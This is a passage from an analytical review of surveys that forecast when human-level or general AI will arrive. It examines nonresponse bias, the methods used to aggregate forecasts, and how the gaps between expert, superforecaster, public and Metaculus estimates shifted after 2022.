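Recipients could also have guessed the topic, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier, well-publicised surveys. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of the rest reached the end. AI Impacts argues that more people would have quit partway through if the content had put many of them off. This argument is good for 2023 but weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

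Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see who was missing. They found a shortage of people from industry, and women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely.

An imbalance like this affects the overall date only if the underrepresented group gives different dates. Asian-educated researchers expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. They made up about 39% of respondents who forecast HLMI, but they responded at 84% of the average rate, which implies they were about 46% of invitees. Raising their share to 46% would move the overall date earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or less than a year. This would not change the regional gap, which depends on which Asian-educated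 researchers answered rather than how many.

Prominent researchers were underrepresented in the earlier surveys of 2016 and 2019, as well as in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the differences between respondents and non-respondents in 2016 as small. The regional differences were small, with 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents having studied in Asia. But non-respondents had 65% more citations on average and had spent 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6 for respondents.

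The 2019 survey also lost many people after they had started. Zhang and colleagues received 524 responses, but 214 respondents didn't answer the forecasting questions, perhaps partly because a technical error left some questions out of some surveys. After other exclusions, 296 people remained, so although 20% of the authors contacted responded, the forecasts come from only 11%.

None of these comparisons can show what non-respondents think. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to answer, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and that group should include nearly all the safety researchers. If 10.3% of respondents in the imaginary survey above were safety researchers, and all of them expected HLMI before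 2040, removing them would lower the share who expected it by then from 40% to 33%.

People may also refuse because they dislike this kind of research. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the research's consequences, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this is. As a better test, AI Impacts suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 and seeing whether the answers change.

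### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey about 50% larger than the 2023 ESPAI. The team collected 165,226 authors' names from AI-related papers on a preprint server and emailed a random 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024. They offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses.

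O'Donovan and colleagues give the UCL survey's response rate as 7.6%, whereas AI Impacts puts it at 4%, because they count different respondents. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 were left after exclusions. Counting only people who finished gives a rate of about 5% for UCL and 14% for the 2023 ESPAI. Payment may explain some of that difference, but UCL's list was also broader, including scientists who only apply AI and social scientists who study it.

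O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked researchers about their attitudes to AI, and included an open question about what worried them most. They didn't ask when AGI would arrive, because they object to asking researchers for such forecasts. In their view, ESPAI treats respondents as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge", and the survey's focus on probabilities reveals little about how uncertain and divided researchers are.

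AI Impacts had answered much the same objection in October 2025. It agrees that researchers' forecasts are unreliable and should be treated as rough estimates. But it argues that whatever policymakers do relies on some guess about the future, and that when no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It also thinks the answers are informative about the field, since they disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it.

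The objection about knowledge matters less when comparing groups, because a timeline estimate shows what someone believes, and two groups can hold different beliefs even if neither has special insight. The objection is more serious if people have no real opinion until they take a survey, and the large effects of question wording suggest this is partly true.

The complaint about hidden diversity is fair when applied to headlines that give only the year 2047, but less fair when applied to ESPAI, whose paper plots a random selection of individual curves beside the average. UCL's approach also hides differences, because someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both agree that AGI is inevitable. In its survey, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither.

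The UCL survey also has a problem with who answers. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people who like such questions were somewhat more likely to respond, and they offered the survey only in English. Of the respondents who named a country, just 8% worked in China, compared with 11% in the UK.

### What each way of recruiting can support

ESPAI and the 2019 survey invited authors from named venues. Anyone can reconstruct a list of these authors, so the response rate is well defined and researchers can look up the people who didn't answer. This method works well for comparing groups of authors, such as those who studied in different regions, and for comparing survey rounds. The choice of venue seems to matter little. In 2023, FAOL estimates from authors at the two original conferences and authors at the added venues differed by about six years, compared with an expected wait of 93 years.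 But the method can't show the views of economists, or of company engineers who don't publish.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose LEAP's experts by hand. Murphy and colleagues say they targeted prominent people "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult", including highly cited scientists, well-known economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. This is a sensible way to learn what influential experts think, but the panel isn't a random sample of any profession. Comparisons between its groups are fair only if similar kinds of people in each group agreed to join.

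Self-selection may affect some of LEAP's expert groups more than others. An economist who volunteers to forecast AI every month probably takes it more seriously than most economists do. Staff at an AI company already work on AI, so those who volunteer probably differ less from their colleagues. If so, LEAP would make economists and industry staff look more alike than they are. This could partly explain why LEAP finds so few differences between its expert groups, but nobody has tested it.

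Surveys of conference attendees can get high response rates, but from narrow populations. Their results can be compared between events if similar proportions of attendees answer. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of those at the AGI conferences responded, but only about 10% of the Greek AI association did. The Greek results may therefore reflect an unusually interested minority, while the AGI conference results describe most attendees.

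On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, people choose whether to join and which questions to answer. There is no list of invitees, so researchers can't calculate a response rate or look up who is missing. The forecasts may still be accurate, and following one question over time can show roughly how users' views change. But the forecasts can't show that forecasters in general expect AGI sooner than AI researchers do, because people who expect AGI soon may be most drawn to the question.

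### Dropout and small groups

A panel that starts out balanced can become less so as people leave. LEAP lost nearly a quarter of its experts between the first two waves, but at least 66% of the experts and superforecasters who answered Wave 1 also answered Wave 8. Dropout distorts the gap between two groups most easily when one loses many more members than the other. The XPT, for example, lost far more experts than superforecasters.

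Dropout is easier to check than ordinary nonresponse because the people who left have already given some answers. Zhang and colleagues tried to recontact the 2016 ESPAI respondents in 2019. With the same method of combining answers used throughout, the 50% year for HLMI was 2058 among everyone who answered in 2016. Among the 49 people whose answers could be matched across the two surveys, it was 2062 in 2016 and 2076 in 2019. Comparing the full 2016 group with the 2019 returners would show a shift of 18 years, but four of those years come from who returned. The other 14 come from changes in the same people's answers, and with only 49 people, even that shift could be chance.

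Small groups give imprecise estimates even when everyone answers. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary between random samples, and for a share p of n people it is √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]. If 40% of LEAP's 76 industry experts expected AGI by some date, the standard error would be √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 76), or 5.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval (about two standard errors either way) would run from 29% to 51%. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 76 is √2 times as large, or about 8 points, so the groups would have to differ by about 16 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. For the 20 panelists at leading AI companies, the interval around 40% would run from 19% to 61%.

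With the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI, the same calculation gives an interval of 38% to 42%, which covers only random sampling error. Allowing either side to be 1.6 times as likely to answer as the other widened the range to between 29% and 52%, and a larger sample would not reduce this added uncertainty.

Small samples also weaken ESPAI's checks for nonresponse bias. Highly cited researchers were less likely to answer in 2023. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between citations and HLMI dates, which suggests that this had little effect on the results, but they compared four groups of only 53 to 63 people. Two groups of that size would have to differ by about 18 points before the difference was clearly more than chance, so the field's most prominent researchers could hold noticeably different views even though the comparison found no significant link.

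## Could the gaps come from how answers are combined?

The smallest gaps between groups could come entirely from how researchers combined the answers, but the largest ones probably don't. ESPAI averages its respondents' probability curves, while LEAP and the XPT report the median answer. These methods can give different dates for the same set of answers, especially when some respondents think the event is centuries away or will never happen.

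### From three answers to one date

Each ESPAI respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded about 8% of nearly 17,800 such answers, mostly because they were incomplete or because the probability fell in later years, which is impossible. They kept answers of "never" and counted them as 100 million years.

They then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to each person's three points. It gives the probability that the event has happened within t years as

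F(t) = (1 ÷ Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ.

Here θ stretches the curve along the time axis, k sets its shape, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each person, a computer looks for the k and θ that make the squared misses as small as possible:

[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]².

Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These were the median answers in 2023 among respondents asked to give a number of years for each probability. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those points.

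The last step is to average the n curves year by year and find where the average reaches one half:

[F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n = 0.5.

In 2023, the researchers' averaged curve reached 50% at 2047, 24 years out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a "median estimate", although it comes from that curve and not from the middle researcher's answer.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. When the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two points and fall far from the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point.

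Fitting a curve to a person's answers can erase their doubt that the event will ever happen. Someone might give a 10% chance within 20 years and 50% within 50, and say the chance will never reach 90%. A curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about a century and then approaches 100%. The miss at the third point adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the total squared error, so the fit still counts as good.

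People asked for probabilities can't write "never", but they can give 0% for every year. Any curve that starts rising late enough then fits perfectly, so the fitting procedure effectively determines the date. At least 15% of the people asked about FAOL in this format in 2023 gave it a 0% chance of happening within 50 years. The combined 50% year for FAOL is 93 years out, well beyond the last year asked about in this format, so it depends partly on how the gamma curves continue. The HLMI date falls within the range of years asked about, so it depends less on how the curves continue.

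### How one person can move a group's date

In this example, two groups have three people each. The individual 50% years are 10, 20 and 200 years away in group A, and 10, 20 and 40 years away in group B. Everyone has an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with k = 1, so the formula becomes F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m) for a person whose 50% year is m years away.

The middle person in both groups says 20 years. By then, the three people in group A think the event is 75%, 50% and 7% likely to have happened, for an average of 44%. In group B the probabilities are 75%, 50% and 29%, for an average of 51%. Group A's averaged curve therefore reaches 50% later, at the t for which

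2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/20) + 2^(−t/200) = 1.5,

which is about 25.5 years. Group B's reaches it after about 19.1 years. The gap of six years comes entirely from one person's tail.

| Method | Group A (10, 20, 200) | Group B (10, 20, 40) | Group A with "never" instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged curves | 25.5 | 19.1 | 29.0 |
| Median of the 50% years | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Median curve | 20 | 20 | 20 |
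| Average after dropping the earliest and latest | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Plain average of the 50% years | 76.7 | 23.3 | 33 million |
| Geometric mean of the 50% years | 34.2 | 20 | About 2,700 |

(The last two figures in the final column count "never" as 100 million years, as AI Impacts did in 2023.)

When curves are averaged, a late date from one person moves the group's date, but making it even later changes little. Moving the third person in group A from 200 years to "never" adds only three and a half years, because their curve was already close to zero for the first few decades. This is why Grace and colleagues reported that their results were insensitive to the number they used for "never". In 2022 they used the latest year that any other respondent gave. If that made a difference, it made the 2022 date slightly too early compared with the 2023 one.

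The tail matters much more at the far end of the curve. The two groups' averaged curves reach 10% after 3.0 and 2.6 years, but they reach 90% after 347 and 82 years.

### Medians, trimming and other methods

A median curve takes the middle probability in each year instead of the average. With an odd number of people, it reaches 50% in the middle person's 50% year, so the table's second and third methods always agree. This is because the middle probability is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the people have reached their own 50% year. "Never" counts as a late answer.

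Trimming is a compromise in which researchers drop a fixed share of the answers at each end, perhaps a tenth, and average the rest. A few people who say "never" then have no effect, but most opinions still count. Grace and colleagues used trimmed averages to test the shift between 2022 and 2023, but did not publish trimmed dates for the regions.

Averaging the years works badly. Among people who were asked in 2023 for the year when FAOL would be 50% likely, Adamczewski's tables show a median wait of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000. Three answers of "never" among nearly 400 people could produce that mean. Leaving out the "never" answers doesn't fully solve the problem. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in experts' forecasts appear to have very fat tails, so huge errors are fairly common. His simulations show that averages of such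 numbers may never stabilize, however many experts are included. Averaging probability curves avoids this because probabilities can't go above 100%.

Medians can also exaggerate a gap, although the worked example makes them look safer than averages. Suppose 52 of 100 people in one group say 20 years and the other 48 say 200, and in a second group the numbers are reversed. The medians are 20 and 200 years, although the groups differ by only four people in 100. If each answer is treated as the median of an exponential probability curve and the curves are averaged within each group, the averages reach 50% after about 49 and 55 years. This matters for FAOL because Adamczewski found that opinion about 2080 and 2100 splits into two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. He found no such split for HLMI.

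Theory doesn't settle which method is best. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a textbook, calls averaging probability distributions a linear opinion pool. It cites a proof that only linear pools have two attractive properties together. The group's probability for an event depends only on its members' probabilities for that event, and if the members all agree, the group's probability matches theirs. But the textbook also cites work showing that, at least in simple cases, averaging is unsatisfactory when experts are far apart, as ESPAI's respondents are.

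### What Adamczewski's reanalysis changed

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data with different choices at each step. His preferred version pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, replaces the gamma distribution with "flexible" curves that pass through all three of a person's points, and takes the median curve.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
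| FAOL, averaged gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues' published 50% year for FAOL is 2116, slightly later than the one in his table.)

His 50% year is 26 years later than the familiar 2047, and nearly all of that difference comes from pooling the two questions. When he kept them separate and used his other preferred settings, the 50% years were very close to the original ones. So the shift mostly reflects the difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations, rather than how different people's answers were combined.

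Taking medians instead of averages mainly changed the ends of the curve. For HLMI, FAOL and all four single jobs Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the averaged one and later rises above it, so the group looks more certain about the date. In his pooled version, 55 years separate the 20% and 80% points, compared with 79 for the original HLMI curve and 792 for FAOL. He rates the numerical effect of using medians as high but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years.

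He also tried two other standard families of curve and a different measure of misfit, log loss, which heavily penalises a curve for turning 90% into near-certainty. None of these changed the combined result much, despite some poor individual fits. He doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. The small changes suggest that the FAOL date doesn't depend much on the gamma curve, at least for the sample as a whole.

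Another method gives extreme probabilities more weight. It converts each probability to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and takes their geometric mean. For two people who say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and this method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method directly, because a single 0% makes the combined answer 0%. When he capped extreme answers, he found that ESPAI's averaging roughly matches a geometric mean of odds that treats everything below about 10% as 10% and everything above about 90% as 90%. He thinks this ignores a lot of information, particularly since half of the respondents were asked directly about the 10% and 90% points.

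Adamczewski's median curve also has a band showing the middle half of respondents, which for 2048 runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. The narrow band around ESPAI's published curve is a confidence interval for the average, which shrinks as the sample grows, however much respondents disagree. Adamczewski acknowledges that some of the wider range comes from differences in wording, but two groups with different dates may still overlap almost completely.

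### Which group gaps depend on the method

| Comparison | How the groups' answers were combined | Likely effect of another method |
|---|---|---|
| Regions, ESPAI 2016 | Averaged curves | Changes the size, not the direction |
| Regions, ESPAI 2023 | Averaged curves | Probably changes only the size |
| Experts and superforecasters, LEAP Wave 8 | Medians | Could remove or reverse the gap |
| Experts and superforecasters, XPT | Medians | Probably changes only the size |
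| AI conferences, 2012–13 | Medians and plain averages | Reverses one gap and widens others |

**Regions.** The 2016 gap between Asian and North American respondents remains under a different method. The headline dates come from averaged curves, which make the North Americans' wait 2.5 times as long as the Asians'. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also reports a regression that uses each person's own 50% year and gives less weight to outliers, and it found a slightly larger ratio of 2.9. A few North Americans whose forecasts have very long tails therefore can't explain the gap. The 44-year difference between the headline dates is less certain. The questions that asked for probabilities at fixed years went no further than 50 years ahead, so the North American date depends partly on how the fitted curves continue after that.

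There is no published regression for 2023, but a rough calculation suggests that tails alone didn't create the regional gap. If everyone has the same exponential curve, except for a fraction f of the later group who say "never", that group's wait becomes log₂[(1 − f) ÷ (0.5 − f)] times as long as the other's. To produce the observed ratio of about 1.6, f would have to be a quarter. People from outside Asia made up about 61% of the sample, so that is 15% of all respondents. About that many did give late dates (among people who gave years, for example, 85% put an even chance of HLMI within 50 years), but most of these dates fell well short of "never". Nearly all the late answers would also have to come from outside Asia. With medians, the gap of 11 years could still be several years larger or smaller.

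To compare groups in LEAP, Murphy and colleagues take each person's 50th-percentile forecast and report the group's median. They cite research in which a simple median performs well at combining forecasts, but that research is about accuracy and doesn't show that medians are the best way to measure a gap between groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates from Wave 8 are conditional on AGI arriving this century. This keeps "never" out of the dates, but someone who gives AGI a 5% chance this century and a conditional date of 2090 counts as much toward the median year as someone who is nearly certain of 2035. An averaged curve would multiply each person's conditional curve by their probability that AGI arrives this century, so the first person would contribute almost nothing. The superforecasters' and experts' medians are only three years apart, so averaging this way could easily change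 which group has the earlier date.

Averaging the experts' answers would probably also raise their estimated chance of AGI by 2039 above the roughly 20% that the medians imply. In the ESPAI data, averages are higher than medians in the early years because a minority give high probabilities and nobody can go below zero. If LEAP's answers have the same pattern, its experts are somewhat closer than the medians suggest to the company leaders and safety researchers who expect AGI in the early 2030s.

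Hadshar also reports medians for the XPT. Using means instead probably wouldn't close the 14-year gap on advanced AI, because the typical superforecaster's range extended at least as far beyond the central date as the typical expert's. The AI experts' separate AGI probabilities are more fragile, because the median of five answers is one person's answer.

The earlier comparison used medians for the XPT's superforecasters and averages for the Samotsvety team. That difference can't explain the gap for 2030, because even Samotsvety's lowest answer was far above the XPT median.

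Müller and Bostrom published both medians and averages for the same answers, so readers can see how the choice affects the gaps. The most-cited authors' 50% year is later than the AGI conference group's when medians are used, but slightly earlier when averages are used. Switching from medians to averages also widens the gap between the AGI group and the philosophy and theory group, from 8 years to 19 for the 50% year and from 15 years to 117 for the 90% year.

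Comparisons across surveys often mix methods too. In the forecasting survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median of forecasters' median dates for HLMI was 2030, 17 years earlier than ESPAI's 2047. Among 2023 ESPAI respondents who answered in years, the median was 20 years, or 2043, so the gap is still 13 years when both figures are medians.

Anyone with the individual answers could check these comparisons by computing averaged, trimmed and median curves for each group. Adamczewski (username tadamcz) has released code and data for the ESPAI timing questions as *espai*, which lets users change the curve, the measure of misfit and the method of combining answers. Its documented settings let users select a question and an answer format, but not a region or type of employer. A regional test would need to match each forecast to the respondent's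 region, possibly using the anonymised answers that AI Impacts has posted. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the 2023 regions, or for LEAP's experts and superforecasters.

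## Which gaps changed after 2022?

Superforecasters have moved closer to AI experts since 2022 and further from the US public. For most other pairs of groups, it is unknown whether the gap has changed, because researchers have rarely surveyed both groups twice on the same question. For example, published AI researchers brought their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, but neither economists nor safety researchers were asked the same question in both years.

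A group's estimate can change even if nobody in it has changed their mind, because the survey may have reached different people. Each year without AGI also rules out the earliest dates, so a person who learns nothing else should move their 50% year later. If their curve is exponential, with the same chance of arrival in every year that AGI hasn't arrived yet, their 50% year always stays the same distance away. Someone with this curve who said "45 years" in 2016 should still say "45 years" in 2022, which moves their 50% year from 2061 to 2067.

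### AI authors before and after ChatGPT

ESPAI's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. (AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure as 2059, but small changes to the code and data cleaning later shifted it.) The date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in about 14 months. Opinion probably did change somewhat even in those first six years, since respondents who still thought HLMI was 45 years away would have given a date of about 2067 in 2022.

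Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% year for FAOL fell by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, while the 50% year for HLMI fell by 13. The expected wait shrank by a little over a third in both cases, from 142 years to 93 for FAOL and from 38 to 24 for HLMI. Only 202 people forecast FAOL in 2022, but when Grace and colleagues tested the shift among people who gave years rather than probabilities, they found that chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.0052).

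Researchers changed their forecasts for nearer milestones by far fewer years than their forecasts for the distant goal. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about single tasks, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition. The year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of success moved earlier for 21 of these tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

AI Impacts invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but those authors gave almost the same HLMI date as the NeurIPS and ICML authors, so the change of sample is a poor explanation for the 13-year shift.

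Newcomers to the field could also explain the shift, since each round invites people who have published recently. Suppose a third of the 2023 respondents were new, the other two thirds still expected to wait 38 years, and everyone's curve was exponential. The newcomers would then have to expect HLMI in about 11 years to bring the combined wait down to 24. But Grace and colleagues found no significant link between time in the field and HLMI dates, so newcomers' forecasts can't have differed that much from everyone else's. Most of the shift must come from researchers who changed their minds, or who would have given a later date if AI Impacts had asked them a year earlier.

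Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but some of their other answers suggest that they did not expect more dramatic consequences from it, which also makes a more excitable sample an unlikely explanation. The average probability that HLMI would turn out extremely badly fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

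The 2022 survey closed about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey took place after the release of both ChatGPT and GPT-4. These systems are the obvious explanation for the change, but widely signed open letters about AI risk and the first serious moves toward regulation also came in 2023. The survey can't separate the effect of using the new systems from the effect of hearing other people discuss them.

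The December 2024 round could show whether the dates kept getting earlier. According to Todd's secondary account, the researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In 2023 the combined forecast for a very similar task was 27 years, or 2050, so this result shows no further move toward earlier dates. The four-year difference may mean nothing, because the 2023 figure comes from averaged curves and Todd reports a median. A single forecast about mathematics also can't show whether the HLMI forecast changed. Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the month AI Impacts released the survey's results.

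### The researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019

Of the 352 people who answered the first ESPAI, 84 replied when Zhang and colleagues contacted them again in 2019. The 49 with matched answers saw the original HLMI definition and the same answer format both times, so a change in sample or wording can't explain why the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076.

The difference was not statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues tested it with methods that included randomly shuffling the answers between years. More than three years had passed between the surveys, so a drift of about three years would be normal even if nobody had changed their mind. The other eleven years could be a real loss of confidence or noise from a small group.

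The new respondents' combined forecast in 2019 was 2060, compared with 2058 for everyone in 2016, using the same method to combine answers. The closeness of these dates is weak evidence that views were stable, because the new respondents were forecasting an easier target. They might well have given a later date under the original definition, as the 49 did.

Neither result suggests that researchers had moved their HLMI dates earlier by 2019, although they had become more optimistic about particular tasks. For example, the year by which they saw a 50% chance of an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller fell from 2059 to 2034. The large move in HLMI dates came after the summer of 2022.

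### LEAP's panel, from mid-2025 to spring 2026

LEAP has asked for a date for AGI only in Wave 8, so it can't yet show whether its panelists' dates have changed. The question it has repeated is about how much AI will have affected human society by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over the ten levels of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by the breadth of their impact. The top of the scale looks like this:

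| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

A panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability the panelist gives each one. In Wave 8, the average expert put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9, 11% on level 10, and the remaining 30% on outcomes less important than electricity.

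The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Its figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 people who completed both waves.

| Expected level in 2040 | Wave 1 (2025) | Wave 8 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| US public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

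A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. Among the matched experts, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice also shifted, from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century".

The net rise in these averages combines large changes in both directions. About 15% of the participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

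If 26% of people moved by more than one point, the standard deviation of the changes is probably around 0.9. Assuming 50 of the 264 were superforecasters, the standard error is about 0.13 for their average change and 0.06 for the experts'. Both groups' increases are about three times their standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance.

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by 0.19 of a level, but the standard error is about 0.14, so the change could fairly easily be due to chance. Superforecasters moved 0.32 of a level further from the public, which is harder to attribute to chance. Experts moved 0.13 of a level further from the public, a borderline result.

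A panelist could raise their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 without expecting AGI any earlier. They might have decided that companies will adopt AI faster, or that less capable systems will matter more, than they had thought.

### Metaculus since 2020

The AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has attracted nearly 2,000 responses. Its four conditions include general robotic ability, which 80,000 Hours considers too demanding because robotics lags behind the rest of AI. But 80,000 Hours also considers the definition too lenient, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

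| When | 50% year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | 6 years |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 years |

The 2025 figure comes from 80,000 Hours' statement that the 25% and 50% years each rose by two years over the following twelve months. About half of that rise may reflect only the passage of time, because on an exponential curve an estimate of 2031 would become 2032 a year later even if opinion had not changed.

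In 2020 Metaculus forecasters expected AGI about ten years later than AI authors expected HLMI in the ESPAI surveys on either side of that year. By early 2025 the Metaculus date had fallen to 16 years before the AI authors' most recent one. AGI and HLMI are defined differently, so neither gap measures disagreement exactly, but a constant difference in definition can't explain a swing of about 26 years. Either Metaculus forecasters changed their minds much more than AI authors did, or the Metaculus question came to attract different people.

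A change in who forecasts is a serious possibility on an open site like Metaculus, especially since AI became a far more popular subject after ChatGPT. Metaculus could check by tracking only the people who forecast in 2020 and kept updating. If their dates moved earlier by as much as the overall forecast did, new arrivals could not have caused the shift.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

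The same few people at the AI Futures Project revise its forecasts several times a year, so when their dates move, their opinions have almost certainly changed. But the dates are hard to compare because the milestones have changed too. *AI 2027* centred on a "superhuman coder", and 80,000 Hours reports a forecast of roughly a 25% chance that one would arrive in 2027. Later updates forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher and an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

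The group had moved away from 2027 by the summer of 2026. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and his colleagues gave later dates. The November update's title ends "in 2027 After All". It is hard to tell from these figures how much later the group's dates became during 2025, because a superhuman coder should arrive before a Superhuman AI Researcher.

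*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a change of method that had less effect than one might expect. The earlier model relied on METR's measurements of task length, which had two serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what task length an Automated Coder would need to reach, and forecasters disagree sharply about whether the trend will speed up.

The August version adds a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, uplift minus one is 0.5, and successive doublings take the uplift to 2, 3, 5 and 9. The method extends this trend until uplift reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. It moved the team's dates only slightly earlier, though members felt more confident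 in them.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much further, mostly because they calculated that AI itself had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. They derived this figure from METR's estimate of the total acceleration in Anthropic's progress. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's date moved by about a year, and his colleagues' dates must have moved by more.

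A surprise this large can mean that the world changed faster than expected or that the measurement is wrong. METR's estimate was very uncertain. The team calls its analysis of where the model went wrong highly preliminary and has not settled on an explanation. If METR lowers its estimate, the group's dates could shift later nearly as quickly as they shifted earlier.

### The gaps, pair by pair

| Groups | Change after 2022 | Basis |
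|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and AI experts | Narrowed; a reversal is unproven | AGI dates in the XPT and LEAP; expected impact within LEAP |
| Superforecasters and the US public | Widened | Expected impact within LEAP (0.32 to 0.64 of a level) |
| AI experts and the US public | Probably widened a little | Expected impact within LEAP (0.68 to 0.81 of a level) |
| Metaculus forecasters and AI authors | Reversed, partly before 2022 | Two separate series with different definitions |
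| Authors who studied in Asia and elsewhere | Cannot be judged | No gap in years for 2022; the ratio of waits has changed little since 2016 |
| Researchers in companies and universities | Cannot be judged | No repeated comparison of dates |
| Company leaders and AI authors | Cannot be judged | No systematic survey of leaders |
| Safety researchers and AI authors | Cannot be judged | No repeated survey of safety researchers |
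| Economists and AI specialists | Cannot be judged | Matching questions from one winter only |
| AI Futures Project and LEAP's experts | Cannot be judged | Only the AI Futures Project has given new dates since May 2026 |

The narrowing gap between superforecasters and experts is the best supported of these changes, because two kinds of evidence support it. The gap in their AGI dates was 14 years in the XPT and almost nothing in LEAP, though the experts were different. Among the same participants within LEAP, superforecasters also moved further than experts toward expecting a high-impact future. On its own, the first result could reflect who took part, and the second could be due to chance.

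The evidence that the public has moved further from both groups comes from a single question about AI's impact. There is no earlier AGI estimate from the same public panel to compare with a later one. The US public may also have moved its AGI dates earlier while still doubting that AI will change society as much as electricity did.

The gap in years between other groups and company leaders or safety researchers is likely to narrow whenever the other groups' dates move much earlier, as probably happened with the regional gap. In 2023, AI authors moved their HLMI date 13 years earlier, which a group that already expected AGI within a decade couldn't have done. Future surveys should therefore report the ratio between groups' expected waits as well as the difference in years.

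### Old dates and recent progress

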